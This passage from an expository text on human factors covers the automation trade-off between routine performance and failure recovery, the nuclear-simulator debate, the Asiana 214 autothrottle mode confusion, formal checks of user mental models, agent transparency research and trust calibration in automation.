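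A later meta-analysis ranked the conditions in this experiment from least to most automated. The degree of automation had a rank correlation of −0.84 with both performance after the failure and situation awareness, where −1 means that every step up in automation made things worse. Its correlation with workload was zero, so a difference in effort doesn't explain the result. Fading skill doesn't explain it either, because that takes far longer than a laboratory session. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

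An experiment that Endsley and Kaber published four years later complicates the idea that automation slows recovery by reducing awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a dynamic control task in which the machine could take over different functions, such as generating options, choosing one, or carrying it out. While the machine worked, performance improved most when it carried out the actions. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered worse. Yet awareness and workload both tended to rise with the level of automation. An operator can therefore understand a situation fairly well and still be slow to regain control.

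Failures also differ in how visible they are. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) found that drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often did not react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly. A pedestrian attracts attention even if the driver is not monitoring the software, whereas a car that has stopped controlling its speed may look much the same as before. Experiments that test only conspicuous hazards will therefore underestimate the out-of-the-loop problem.

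### The trade-off across 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 such experiments in the meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised for its reliance on students. Its central claim is that a higher degree of automation improves routine work but makes failures worse. This is known as the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

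The experiments used very different tasks and effect sizes were seldom reported, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation. A condition counted as more automated if the machine took over a later stage (choosing an action rather than analysing information) or did more within the same stage. They then ranked the same conditions by results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures the correlation between two rankings on a scale from −1 to +1, and then averaged the values across experiments.

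| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

These averages combine conflicting results. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and showed no trend in four. Workload fell in six and rose in two. The averages also measure only how consistently results rose or fell, so a designer can't tell from a correlation of −0.34 whether operators will be half a second or ten seconds slower.

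Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, contributed one of the clearest cases of the trade-off, with correlations of +0.91 for routine performance and −0.82 after a failure. They describe out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity as a loss of both awareness and manual skill, and note that researchers had often assumed a medium degree of automation would avoid it. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and her colleagues gives little support to that assumption. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk at failure, and they found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without that risk.

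They found that the step from automation that only gathers or analyses information to automation that also chooses or carries out actions seemed to matter more than the others. In the six experiments that compared the two, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. Their explanation was that operators who choose actions themselves keep their understanding of the situation current. In the motorway car, a display that marks a closing gap in the next lane still leaves the driver to judge whether to move. If software makes the lane change, the driver no longer has to make that judgement and has one less reason to keep track of the traffic. The researchers advised keeping operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure is a serious concern.

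That advice is sensible, but the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. One of those two was the study by Manzey and colleagues.

The meta-analysis did not find a smaller trade-off in experiments with clearer displays of the automated process. With so few experiments, the researchers were reluctant to conclude that such displays don't help. The results therefore show what tends to happen as automation increases, but not how much a good interface could change it.

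### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with eight crews of licensed professionals in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant and its whole control room. The crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief valves. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedure.

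In every scenario, one relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not go on to its next step, and the crew had to close a second valve by hand. A later disturbance and reactor shutdown exposed the stuck valve again, and the crew had to act quickly to limit the loss of coolant.

More automation neither worsened the crews' handling of the failure nor reduced their workload. Contrary to prediction, situation awareness increased with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

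*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by four researchers including Wickens and Onnasch, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, argued that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns automation that breaks down or gives bad advice, but here a valve broke while the procedure system worked as designed. Such a system is meant to help crews manage plant faults, so more of this automation might well improve their performance.

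This objection has some force, but less than it first seems. The stuck valve stopped the automated procedure, so the crew lost its help when they needed it. However, the experiment did not test an aid that gives wrong instructions. That failure may be more dangerous because nothing prompts the operator to take over.

The awareness result looks more doubtful. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure may therefore have reflected general knowledge of the plant more than awareness at the time. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, contradicting the awareness result, and Wickens and colleagues thought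 that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports too little weight.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalyzed the experiment with data from two more scenarios. They estimated the reanalysis's statistical power at 0.94 and again found no effect on response time or task performance. This reasonably answers the objection about sample size, but the experiment had no measure of routine performance, so half of the predicted trade-off went untested. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 comparison had nevertheless listed a null result from the same experiment under routine work.

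The scenarios also involved little surprise. Every crew met a stuck valve in all four, and could observe it before the disturbance that made it urgent. The task was not trivial, since crews varied considerably in how soon they found the solution and some never did. But people usually detect a second failure better than a first, and an operator who has just seen a fault is hardly out of the loop in the way a driver is after an uneventful hour.

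The experiment is a good reason not to assume that automating a procedure will harm a trained crew, but it shows much less about a person who must notice a rare failure without warning. Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident reports often mention lost awareness and related problems as possible causes, which shows that professionals can suffer from them. But these reports seldom cover flights on which a crew handled the same failure well, so they can't show how often more automation makes recovery worse.

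Jamieson and Skraaning criticized the meta-analysis in 2018, suggesting that its predictions for simple laboratory tasks would probably improve if the few studies of non-students were removed. Its reliance on students could be an advantage when applying it to cars, because a motorist with no special training and no crew resembles the students more than the licensed operators.

### Recent studies of cars and drones

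Studies of real driving systems have also produced conflicting results, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to conduct a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies found that partial automation, in which the driver must still supervise, left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Findings on glances away from the road were also mixed, with some studies recording a marked increase. A designer therefore can't infer from a car's level of automation what the driver's workload is or where the driver is looking.

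The type of vehicle also matters. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, researchers at Cranfield University compared supervising a self-driving car with supervising a drone. Eighteen postgraduates and research staff watched simulated scenes through four camera views. The vehicle moved by itself for about ten seconds, then an alert sounded and up to three other vehicles converged on it at 15 metres per second. Hazards could approach the car from eight places, all on one plane, and the drone from 14 places at three heights.

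With the cameras alone, participants rated their own awareness at an average of 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. They found the drone more demanding and reported giving it more attention but understanding less of what was happening. An interface that works for a car may therefore need to be redesigned for a drone, even if the software does the same share of the work.

The researchers also tried a vest that vibrated on the part of the body corresponding to each hazard's position. With the vest and the cameras together, average awareness ratings rose to 25.5 for the car and 21.5 for the drone, with no reliable increase in workload. This fits the idea that an interface can restore missing feedback. With the vest on and the screens off, the ratings were 23.7 and 21.5, which were still higher than with the cameras alone. That result should make a designer suspicious, because the vest signaled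 only the hazards' positions, which was what participants had to report. Since the ratings are self-reports on SART, they may partly reflect how simple the task felt.

The participants never had to take control, and an alert signaled the hazards within seconds. The experiment therefore provides evidence about feedback and scene difficulty, but not about the long, uneventful monitoring that reduces vigilance.

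### The automation conundrum and a worked example

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* describes the automation conundrum, in which operators become less able to take over as a system becomes more reliable. This happens because each improvement removes some of the occasions on which they would have looked closely or practised.

It would be a mistake to conclude that more reliable automation makes the whole system more dangerous. That depends on whether failures become rare faster than they become costly. An invented example shows how the two combine. Let *r* be the loss per hour in routine operation, from small errors and inefficiency, *f* the loss each time the automation fails, and *p* the number of failures per hour. The expected loss per hour is then:

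loss = *r* + *p* × *f*

Suppose that low automation has *r* = 10 and *f* = 100, and high automation has *r* = 4 and *f* = 1,000. High automation lowers the total by 6 in every routine hour but raises it by 900 at each failure. If both fail equally often, the two are equal when 900 × *p* = 6, so *p* is about 0.0067, or one failure in 150 hours. High automation is better only if failures are rarer than that.

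Suppose a better interface halves the loss at a failure under high automation, from 1,000 to 500, perhaps by showing the operator what has stopped working and what to do first. The extra loss per failure drops from 900 to 400, and the break-even point moves to 6 ÷ 400 = 0.015 failures per hour, or one failure in about 67 hours.

| Failures per 1,000 hours | Loss per hour, low automation | Loss per hour, high automation | Loss per hour, high automation with better failure support |
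|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 6.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 19.0 | 11.5 |
| 30 | 13.0 | 34.0 | 19.0 |

The support helps little when failures are very rare, and a great deal near the old break-even point. The extra display may also distract operators. If this raises the routine loss from 4 to 5, the break-even point falls back to 5 ÷ 400 = 0.0125, which is still nearly twice the original.

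By the same arithmetic, making automation more reliable can reduce the expected loss despite the conundrum. Suppose engineers make the highly automated system ten times more reliable, so that *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, but its operators get less practice and the loss from each failure rises from 1,000 to 3,000. The expected loss still halves, from 14 to 7 per hour. It would increase only if the loss from each failure rose more than tenfold.

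*p* is hard to estimate for very rare failures, and *f* varies with the failure and the person handling it. An average also equates one disaster with many small losses, which the people exposed to the disaster may not accept. Where a failure could kill, a designer may have to limit *f* however small *p* is, as Bainbridge did in demanding a reliable automatic response to the fastest reactor faults.

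## Showing modes, intentions and limits

The cost of a failure depends partly on how quickly the operator realises that the machine is not doing what they expected. When software decides what a car does next, the driver can find out only from the display or from the way the car moves. The display of a supervised motorway car therefore has to add several kinds of information:

| What the display adds | Example | What can happen without it |
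|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Lane-keeping is on, speed control is off | The driver leaves the braking to software that is not braking |
| Next action | Lane change in four seconds | The driver mistakes a planned move for a fault and steers against it |
| Reason | Slow lorry ahead | The driver cannot tell whether the car has misread the road |
| Uncertainty | Lane markings faint | The driver watches no more closely than on a clear road |
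| Limit of competence | Cannot steer through the roadworks in 2 km | The driver expects the car to cope |

Researchers have studied modes for longest, because airliners acquired a great many of them in the 1980s and pilots lost track.

### Mode error and automation surprise

A mode error occurs when a person does the right thing for one mode while the machine is in another. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a remote control that works four devices. Someone presses "VCR" and starts a film, then the phone rings and they press "mute". Nothing happens, because the remote is still sending commands to the video recorder and only the television has a mute function. The buttons look the same in every mode, so the user has to remember which device they selected last.

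Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits at Ohio State University in the 1990s, pointed out that an aircraft's automation can change mode by itself, for instance when it reaches a target altitude or when the aircraft is about to enter an unsafe condition. A pilot who has touched nothing can therefore be wrong about the current mode. If the aircraft then does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect, researchers call it an automation surprise.

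Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight. Fourteen had experience of highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Only one pilot could predict the whole sequence of mode indications during a take-off run. When the experimenters made the pilots abandon a take-off, four responded correctly. Most of the others did not understand what the automatic throttle was doing at that point, and a few understood it but could not apply that knowledge in time.

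The experimenters also cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The matching symbols vanished from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. A missing symbol is a weak cue, and so is a green light that goes out when a car's lane-keeping stops.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), found that the pilot flying the plane had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, and that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

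On the 777, both the autothrottle and the autopilot can control airspeed, the autothrottle by moving the thrust levers and the autopilot by raising or lowering the nose. Which one does so depends on the autothrottle's mode. In "speed" mode, the autothrottle keeps the airspeed that the crew have selected. In "thrust" mode, it supplies power for a climb or descent while the autopilot controls the airspeed. In "hold" mode, it stops moving the levers.

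The aviation writer James Albright reproduces the investigators' account of the last minute and a half, on which this timeline draws:

| Time | Event | Autothrottle mode | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:25 | Too high on the approach, the pilot flying selects "flight level change", apparently to descend faster. The selected altitude is 3,000 feet, which is above the aircraft, so the system begins a climb. | Speed, then thrust | 172 |
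| 11:26:33 | He has disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. | Thrust, then hold | about 165 |
| 11:26:38 | The crew select a target speed of 137 knots. | Hold | 165 |
| 11:27:15 | The aircraft passes 500 feet, and its speed reaches the target. | Hold | 137 |
| 11:27:39 | A caution alert sounds at 124 feet. | Hold | 114 |
| 11:27:43 | The instructor, who is monitoring, calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward. | Hold, then thrust | about 110 |
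| 11:27:50 | The aircraft hits the seawall. | Thrust | 106 |

The pilot flying, a captain training on the 777, had set 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier as the height to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. He told investigators he expected the autothrottle to maintain the selected speed whenever it was on, and to take over again when he let go of the levers after moving them by hand. He also expected it to add power if the aircraft became dangerously slow, as he remembered from the Airbus A320. The 777 did have such a feature, but an investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation explained that it did not work in hold mode. At about 200 feet the instructor saw that the speed was low and wondered whether the autothrottle had failed, but it was working as Boeing had designed it.

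The cockpit did show the mode, with the word "HOLD" at the top of each pilot's main display and a green box around it for the first ten seconds. AIN (2014) reported a dispute over responsibility in which Boeing pointed to "numerous cues" that the crew could have seen or felt, while Asiana criticised the autothrottle's design and said the low-speed alert came too late for a recovery.

Boeing was right that the information was there, but the timing made it easy to miss. The aircraft was still well above its target speed when hold mode began, so the crew wanted idle thrust and a falling airspeed. Speed mode would have looked much the same. The two modes began to look different only when the speed reached 137 knots and kept falling, about 40 seconds after the change. By then the green box that drew attention to the change had been gone for half a minute.

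The label "HOLD" was also weak because it described what happens to the levers, when the crew needed to know that nothing was controlling the airspeed. A message that said so, and appeared when the speed fell below the target, would have contradicted the pilot's belief more clearly. It is less certain that a tired crew would have acted on it in time.

Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that hold mode lets pilots adjust the thrust briefly by moving the levers, whereas pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to do so. But few people seem to have understood the mode's consequences. According to FlightGlobal, a test pilot for the US aviation regulator who flew the similar system on the Boeing 787 told investigators "he did not understand this feature either". The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that crews widely knew about it. The investigators described the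 same sequence of actions to four of Asiana's instructors and asked what the autothrottle would do. Two answered correctly, one answered incorrectly and one did not know.

Another hidden link between controls could have saved the flight. Each pilot has a flight director, which draws guidance bars on the display. If the autopilot and both flight directors are off at the same time, the autothrottle returns to speed mode. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off on a visual approach, then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. The NTSB investigators' slides show that this time the two were never off together. A pilot who thinks the switch only removes lines from a screen has no reason to suspect that it also affects the engines.

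The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent and their poor monitoring of airspeed first among the causes. It listed as contributing factors fatigue and the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The approach had also failed the airline's stability criteria at 500 feet, and the crew should have abandoned it then. So a clearer mode display would have dealt with only one of several contributors. Boeing could still have found that one during design, because the gap between the machine's rules and the pilot's idea of them follows from the rules alone.

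### Running the machine and the user's idea of it together

Asaf Degani experienced such a gap in his own car. On a rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour, he set the cruise control to that speed. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing on the dashboard showed that it was engaged. He lifted his foot to coast down the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control cut in and the car surged into a junction, which happened to be empty.

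Andre and Degani analysed the incident by writing out the states of the car and driver. Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann later developed this approach into a formal check, which a designer can carry out before anyone builds the device:

1. Describe the machine as a state machine, meaning a list of its states and the events that move it from one to another.
2. Describe the user's idea of the machine in the same way, including only what training and the display tell the user.
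3. Decide which states of the two descriptions ought to go together.
4. Start both in matching states, apply every possible event to both at once, and record every pair of states that they can reach.
5. Look for pairs that do not match.

A simplified cruise control needs only three states. In *manual*, the driver controls the speed and the system has nothing to resume. In *active*, the car keeps the set speed. In *override*, the driver is pressing the accelerator to go faster, but the system stays engaged and becomes active again when the speed falls back to the set value. Braking in active or override returns the car to manual.

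Suppose the driver's idea has just two states, "I control the speed" and "the car controls the speed", and that the driver assumes the accelerator cancels the cruise control, as the brake does. Running the two together gives this:

| Event | State of the car | Driver's idea | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Manual | I control the speed | Yes |
| Driver presses "set" at 40 mph | Active | The car controls the speed | Yes |
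| Driver accelerates to 60 mph | Override | I control the speed | Yes |
| Driver lifts off, and speed falls to 40 mph | Active | I control the speed | No |

The car has three states and the driver has two, which makes six possible pairs. Four of them can occur, and the search finds the one whose states do not match and the shortest route to it. The third row looks fine because the driver does control the speed at 60. A tester who tried each function separately would probably never drive the whole sequence.

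Degani and Heymann's check also finds two less obvious defects, which they call blocking and augmenting states. In a blocking state, the machine can change mode in a way that is missing from the user's understanding of it. In an augmenting state, the user expects a change that the machine will not make. For example, a driver switches the cruise control off and on again, then presses "resume" and wrongly expects the car to return to its old speed.

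One remedy is to teach drivers about override, which adds a third state to their mental model and makes every pair in the table match. But this works only while the driver remembers pressing "set". Andre and Degani required that a user be able to tell the state from the display alone, and in Degani's car the switches were in the same position in manual and in override. A driver who understood the system perfectly but had forgotten whether they had pressed "set" could not have predicted whether the car would coast or hold 40. A small "40" that stays lit in active and override, and goes out in manual, removes the ambiguity.

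The designer could also make the cruise control behave as drivers already expect, so that it cancels whenever the driver accelerates well past the set speed. Drivers would then have to press "resume" after each long overtaking manoeuvre, but that is a much smaller problem than an unexpected surge on an exit ramp.

*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes formal verification as a way to prove mathematically that a suitably scaled model of a system has, or lacks, some desirable property. The proof applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. On the 777, a check that took the pilot's understanding of the autothrottle from the manual might have found nothing wrong, because hold mode has its own label, but one based on what he actually believed would have found a mismatch as soon as he pulled the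 levers back. Designers therefore have to find out what users believe before they run the check, and in this case a few interviews with instructors would have revealed a good deal. The check also assumes that the user reads every indication, which the Asiana crew did not.

### Three levels of transparency

A mode label is enough when a mode has a few fixed rules that the operator can learn. When software assesses a situation and proposes a plan, the operator also has to judge whether the plan is good, so the interface needs to show more than a label.

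The usual framework for deciding what such software should show is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, with the machine itself as part of the situation. For a motorway car that proposes to overtake, the levels would look like this:

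- Level 1 covers the machine's goals and intended actions: "Moving to the overtaking lane."
- Level 2 adds the reasoning: "The lorry ahead is doing 80 km/h, and the gap in the next lane is 90 metres."
- Level 3 adds the projected outcome: "Past the lorry in 20 seconds. The car behind may have to brake."

Designers often put uncertainty at level 3, since it concerns what may happen. Its level matters less than whether people can use the information, and experiments on this have had mixed results.

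### What happens when operators get explanations

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on a task in which people directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software offered a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and in three of every eight the software's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As transparency increased, people performed better and trusted the software more. They did not take longer, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload. Earlier research, by contrast, had found that operators needed more time and effort when transparency was higher.

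Later experiments on similar tasks have mostly had similar results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, with up to 25 seconds per mission to accept or reject the vehicle a program recommended. The program was right 75% of the time. The low-transparency display showed how the program had weighed each vehicle's speed, fuel use and visibility. The high-transparency display also showed which conditions, such as rain, the program had factored in and their predicted effect on each plan. With more transparency, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

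These tasks separate two skills that an average score can hide, namely accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. An invented example with 100 missions, 75 of them with correct advice, shows why the difference matters:

| Display | Correct advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Explanation that helps people recognise good advice | 69 | 15 | 84 |
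| Explanation that makes people agree more often | 69 | 10 | 79 |

With the display in the last row, people make more right decisions than with the basic display, but they accept 15 wrong recommendations instead of ten. If accepting a wrong recommendation causes a collision and rejecting a good one causes a short delay, this display is the worst of the three.

The 2024 paper describes two earlier experiments by Monica Tatasciore and colleagues in which transparency helped people tell good advice from bad but also made them more inclined to agree. Most of the gain came from accepting correct advice. In a 2021 experiment by Adella Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling it from the right advice. A detailed account of a calculation can evidently make the answer look sound to someone who doesn't check it.

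People also seem to check less when the software is usually right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* divided 193 people between a more reliable and a less reliable automated adviser, each with medium or high transparency. High transparency helped people reject bad advice from the less reliable adviser but did not stop them from accepting bad advice from the more reliable one. This fits Endsley's automation conundrum.

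Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that the extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. They had expected it to be most useful to people who had to decide without one, and these people did appear to study it more closely. Perhaps people find it easier to check a specific proposal against the facts than to work out an answer from them. If so, a display that lists everything the motorway car has detected will help less than one that marks what is relevant to the lane change the car is about to make.

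The evidence for showing uncertainty is weaker still. In the 2024 experiment, about half the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, but this brought no overall benefit. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they took longer. Sarter and John McGuirl's 2006 experiment on in-flight icing had a somewhat better result. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence, updated case by case, were less inclined to follow it blindly than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, some of them did the opposite of whatever the system advised when its confidence was low. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies based on Chen's model, reports that trust rose with transparency up to a point, and that adding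 uncertainty to the display did not raise it further. Showing uncertainty is meant to match trust to reliability (trust calibration), so the lack of a further rise is not a defect.

An operator can respond to a confidence figure only by trusting the machine less. "Lane markings faint" is more useful to a driver than "70% confident" because the driver can check it by looking at the road.

Most of these participants were students, so a test with professionals is especially valuable. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers a vessel to avoid collisions and groundings. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*,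 the dissertation that includes the experiment.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), a review of 17 experiments, found a similar trend overall, though it varied considerably between tasks. Several experiments reported more accurate decisions, and some reported faster reactions, for instance to disturbances in a plant. The reviewers considered the benefits promising for people who respond to proposals or supervise a machine, but did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitor.

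This limits how far car designers can apply the research. A student with 25 seconds to consider a plan can read the reasons for it, but the motorway car covers 750 metres in that time. When the car announces a lane change in advance, it can show levels 1 and 2 if the driver can take them in at a glance. When something goes wrong without notice, the driver has time to take in only a direction and perhaps a single word. Reasons are more useful before the event, when they can show the driver that the car's model of the road is wrong, or afterwards, when they can explain why it braked.

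### Showing the limits of the process

A designer can write explanations only for situations that the software recognises. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in the early 1990s, addresses situations that nobody foresaw. It displays the physical constraints on the process. Even an unforeseen fault has to break one of those constraints or push the process towards one, so the operator can see it happening.

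A water tank gives a simple case. The water in the tank must change at a rate equal to what flows in minus what flows out:

change in volume = inflow − outflow

Suppose a tank's sensors show 10 litres per second flowing in and 6 flowing out. The volume should rise by 4 litres per second, but the level gauge shows it falling by 1, which leaves 5 litres per second unaccounted for. A conventional screen shows the three readings in separate places, each plausible on its own, and the operator has to do the subtraction. An ecological display might draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below, with a line joining their ends. The slope of the line shows how fast the level should change, so a level that moves the wrong way stands out at once. The operator can then tell that something is wrong and roughly how large the discrepancy is, but not yet whether the cause is a leak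 or a faulty sensor.

To decide what to display, the designer describes the plant at several levels, which Rasmussen called an abstraction hierarchy. The top level is the plant's purpose, such as delivering water at a certain temperature. The next levels down are the balances of mass and energy, then functions such as pumping and heating, and finally the individual pumps and valves. An operator who sees the energy balance fail can move down the hierarchy to find the component responsible, or move up to see whether the plant can still meet its purpose in another way.

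William Pawlak and Vicente tested the idea in 1996 on a simulated plant with two reservoirs. One group had a conventional display of the components, and the other had an ecological display that added the higher-level functions. After weeks of practice, the groups performed about equally well in normal operation. A difference appeared only when the experimenters introduced faults, which the group with the ecological display detected faster and diagnosed more accurately.

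The method suits processes that obey known equations and have sensors in the right places. A broken flow meter upsets the balance just as a leak does. In a large plant, the designer also has to fit many balances onto a few screens. *Adaptive HMI for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Kingsley, Mieses and Jenkins, describes a prototype that addresses the lack of space with physical buttons containing small screens. The buttons change with the state of the system, so an operator dealing with a fault can move between overall functions and single components. However, buttons that change function also create modes, which can cause the kind of error Andre and Degani described with the remote control.

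Traffic does not obey a neat balance, but parts of driving do have physical limits. A car travelling at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* needs a distance *d* to stop:

*d* = *v*² ÷ 2*a*

A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop if it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and 150 metres if a wet road halves its braking. If spray limits its sensors to 120 metres, the car can no longer stop in time for a stationary object first detected at that distance. A display could show the stopping distance and the sensing distance as two bars side by side, so that the driver sees the margin shrink from 45 metres to nothing as the rain gets heavier. The same display works for fog, a dirty camera or worn tyres without a separate warning for each, provided the car can estimate its grip and its sensing range.

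### Controllers without a list of modes

Many newer cars and robots use learned controllers, which are neural networks that engineers train on examples or by trial and error rather than program with rules. Such a controller may turn camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands. Engineers can still give the system a few outer modes, such as on, off and requesting a takeover, and run Degani and Heymann's check on those. Within "on", however, the controller may have no separate state for following a lorry or yielding to a merging car, and the display then has no label to show for these actions.

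The car's next action is the easiest thing to recover from the network. If the network produces a path for the next few seconds, the screen can draw that path over a picture of the road, and the driver can see whether it goes round the obstacle ahead. A network that produces only the steering angle for the next instant provides no path to draw. Engineers then have to predict separately what the car will do, and the prediction can be wrong.

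Reasons are harder to show accurately. In the experiment with 131 students, the explanations described the program's actual calculation, but a caption such as "slowing for pedestrian" may come from a second program that describes the scene, while the controller slowed the car because of a shadow. Engineers can test for this by removing the pedestrian from a recorded scene and running the controller again. If the car still slows, the caption is false. Since true explanations can already make people too ready to agree, plausible false ones could do more harm than no caption.

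It is also unclear how much information about a machine's intentions an operator can use while working. Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, plans to test this by having people follow a robot's mission through virtual-reality displays that show different amounts of information about its intentions, and measuring their performance and mental effort. Measuring both is sensible because a display that improves understanding on a quiet mission may overload the same operator on a busy one.

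A neural network's confidence estimate is a poor guide to its limits, because it can be high in a scene unlike anything in the training data. Physical limits apply whether an engineer wrote the controller's rules or a network learned them. For example, a car that needs 150 metres to stop but can detect obstacles only 120 metres ahead is going too fast.

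## Trust, alarms and reliance

If a display shows that the car needs more distance to stop than its sensors cover, the driver has a physical reason to slow down. Few cars have such a display, and no driver can check everything the software does, so drivers often have to decide based on how much they trust it. Designers add alarms so that operators can check less, but this works only if operators act when an alarm sounds and can safely relax when none does.

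### Matching trust to the machine

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine. A driver may trust lane-keeping but not bother to switch it on for two minutes of driving, or distrust it but use it while looking for an exit. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what operators do.

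Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Too much trust tends to lead to overreliance, which Lee and See call misuse, and too little tends to lead to underuse, which they call disuse. They illustrate overreliance with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground in 1995 after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for a day or more. Their example of underuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. Kraus and colleagues (2019) note in *The more you know* that a distrustful driver may likewise keep control when the automation would have driven more safely.

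A driver's trust should match what the system can do in each situation, not just on average. Suppose lane-keeping copes with 99 of every 100 dry stretches of motorway, 95 in heavy rain and 60 with roadworks. A driver who expects it to cope with about 95 everywhere is nearly right overall but greatly overestimates it in roadworks. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. They also want trust to be specific to each function. After a month of smooth steering, a driver may feel that the car will also brake for a stationary lorry, although the steering is no evidence of that.

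### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed two forms of overreliance that researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of automation while other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to let a decision aid replace one's own search for evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

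In the best-known complacency experiment, by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. The constant-reliability group detected about 33% of the automation's failures, and the other group about 82%. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures.

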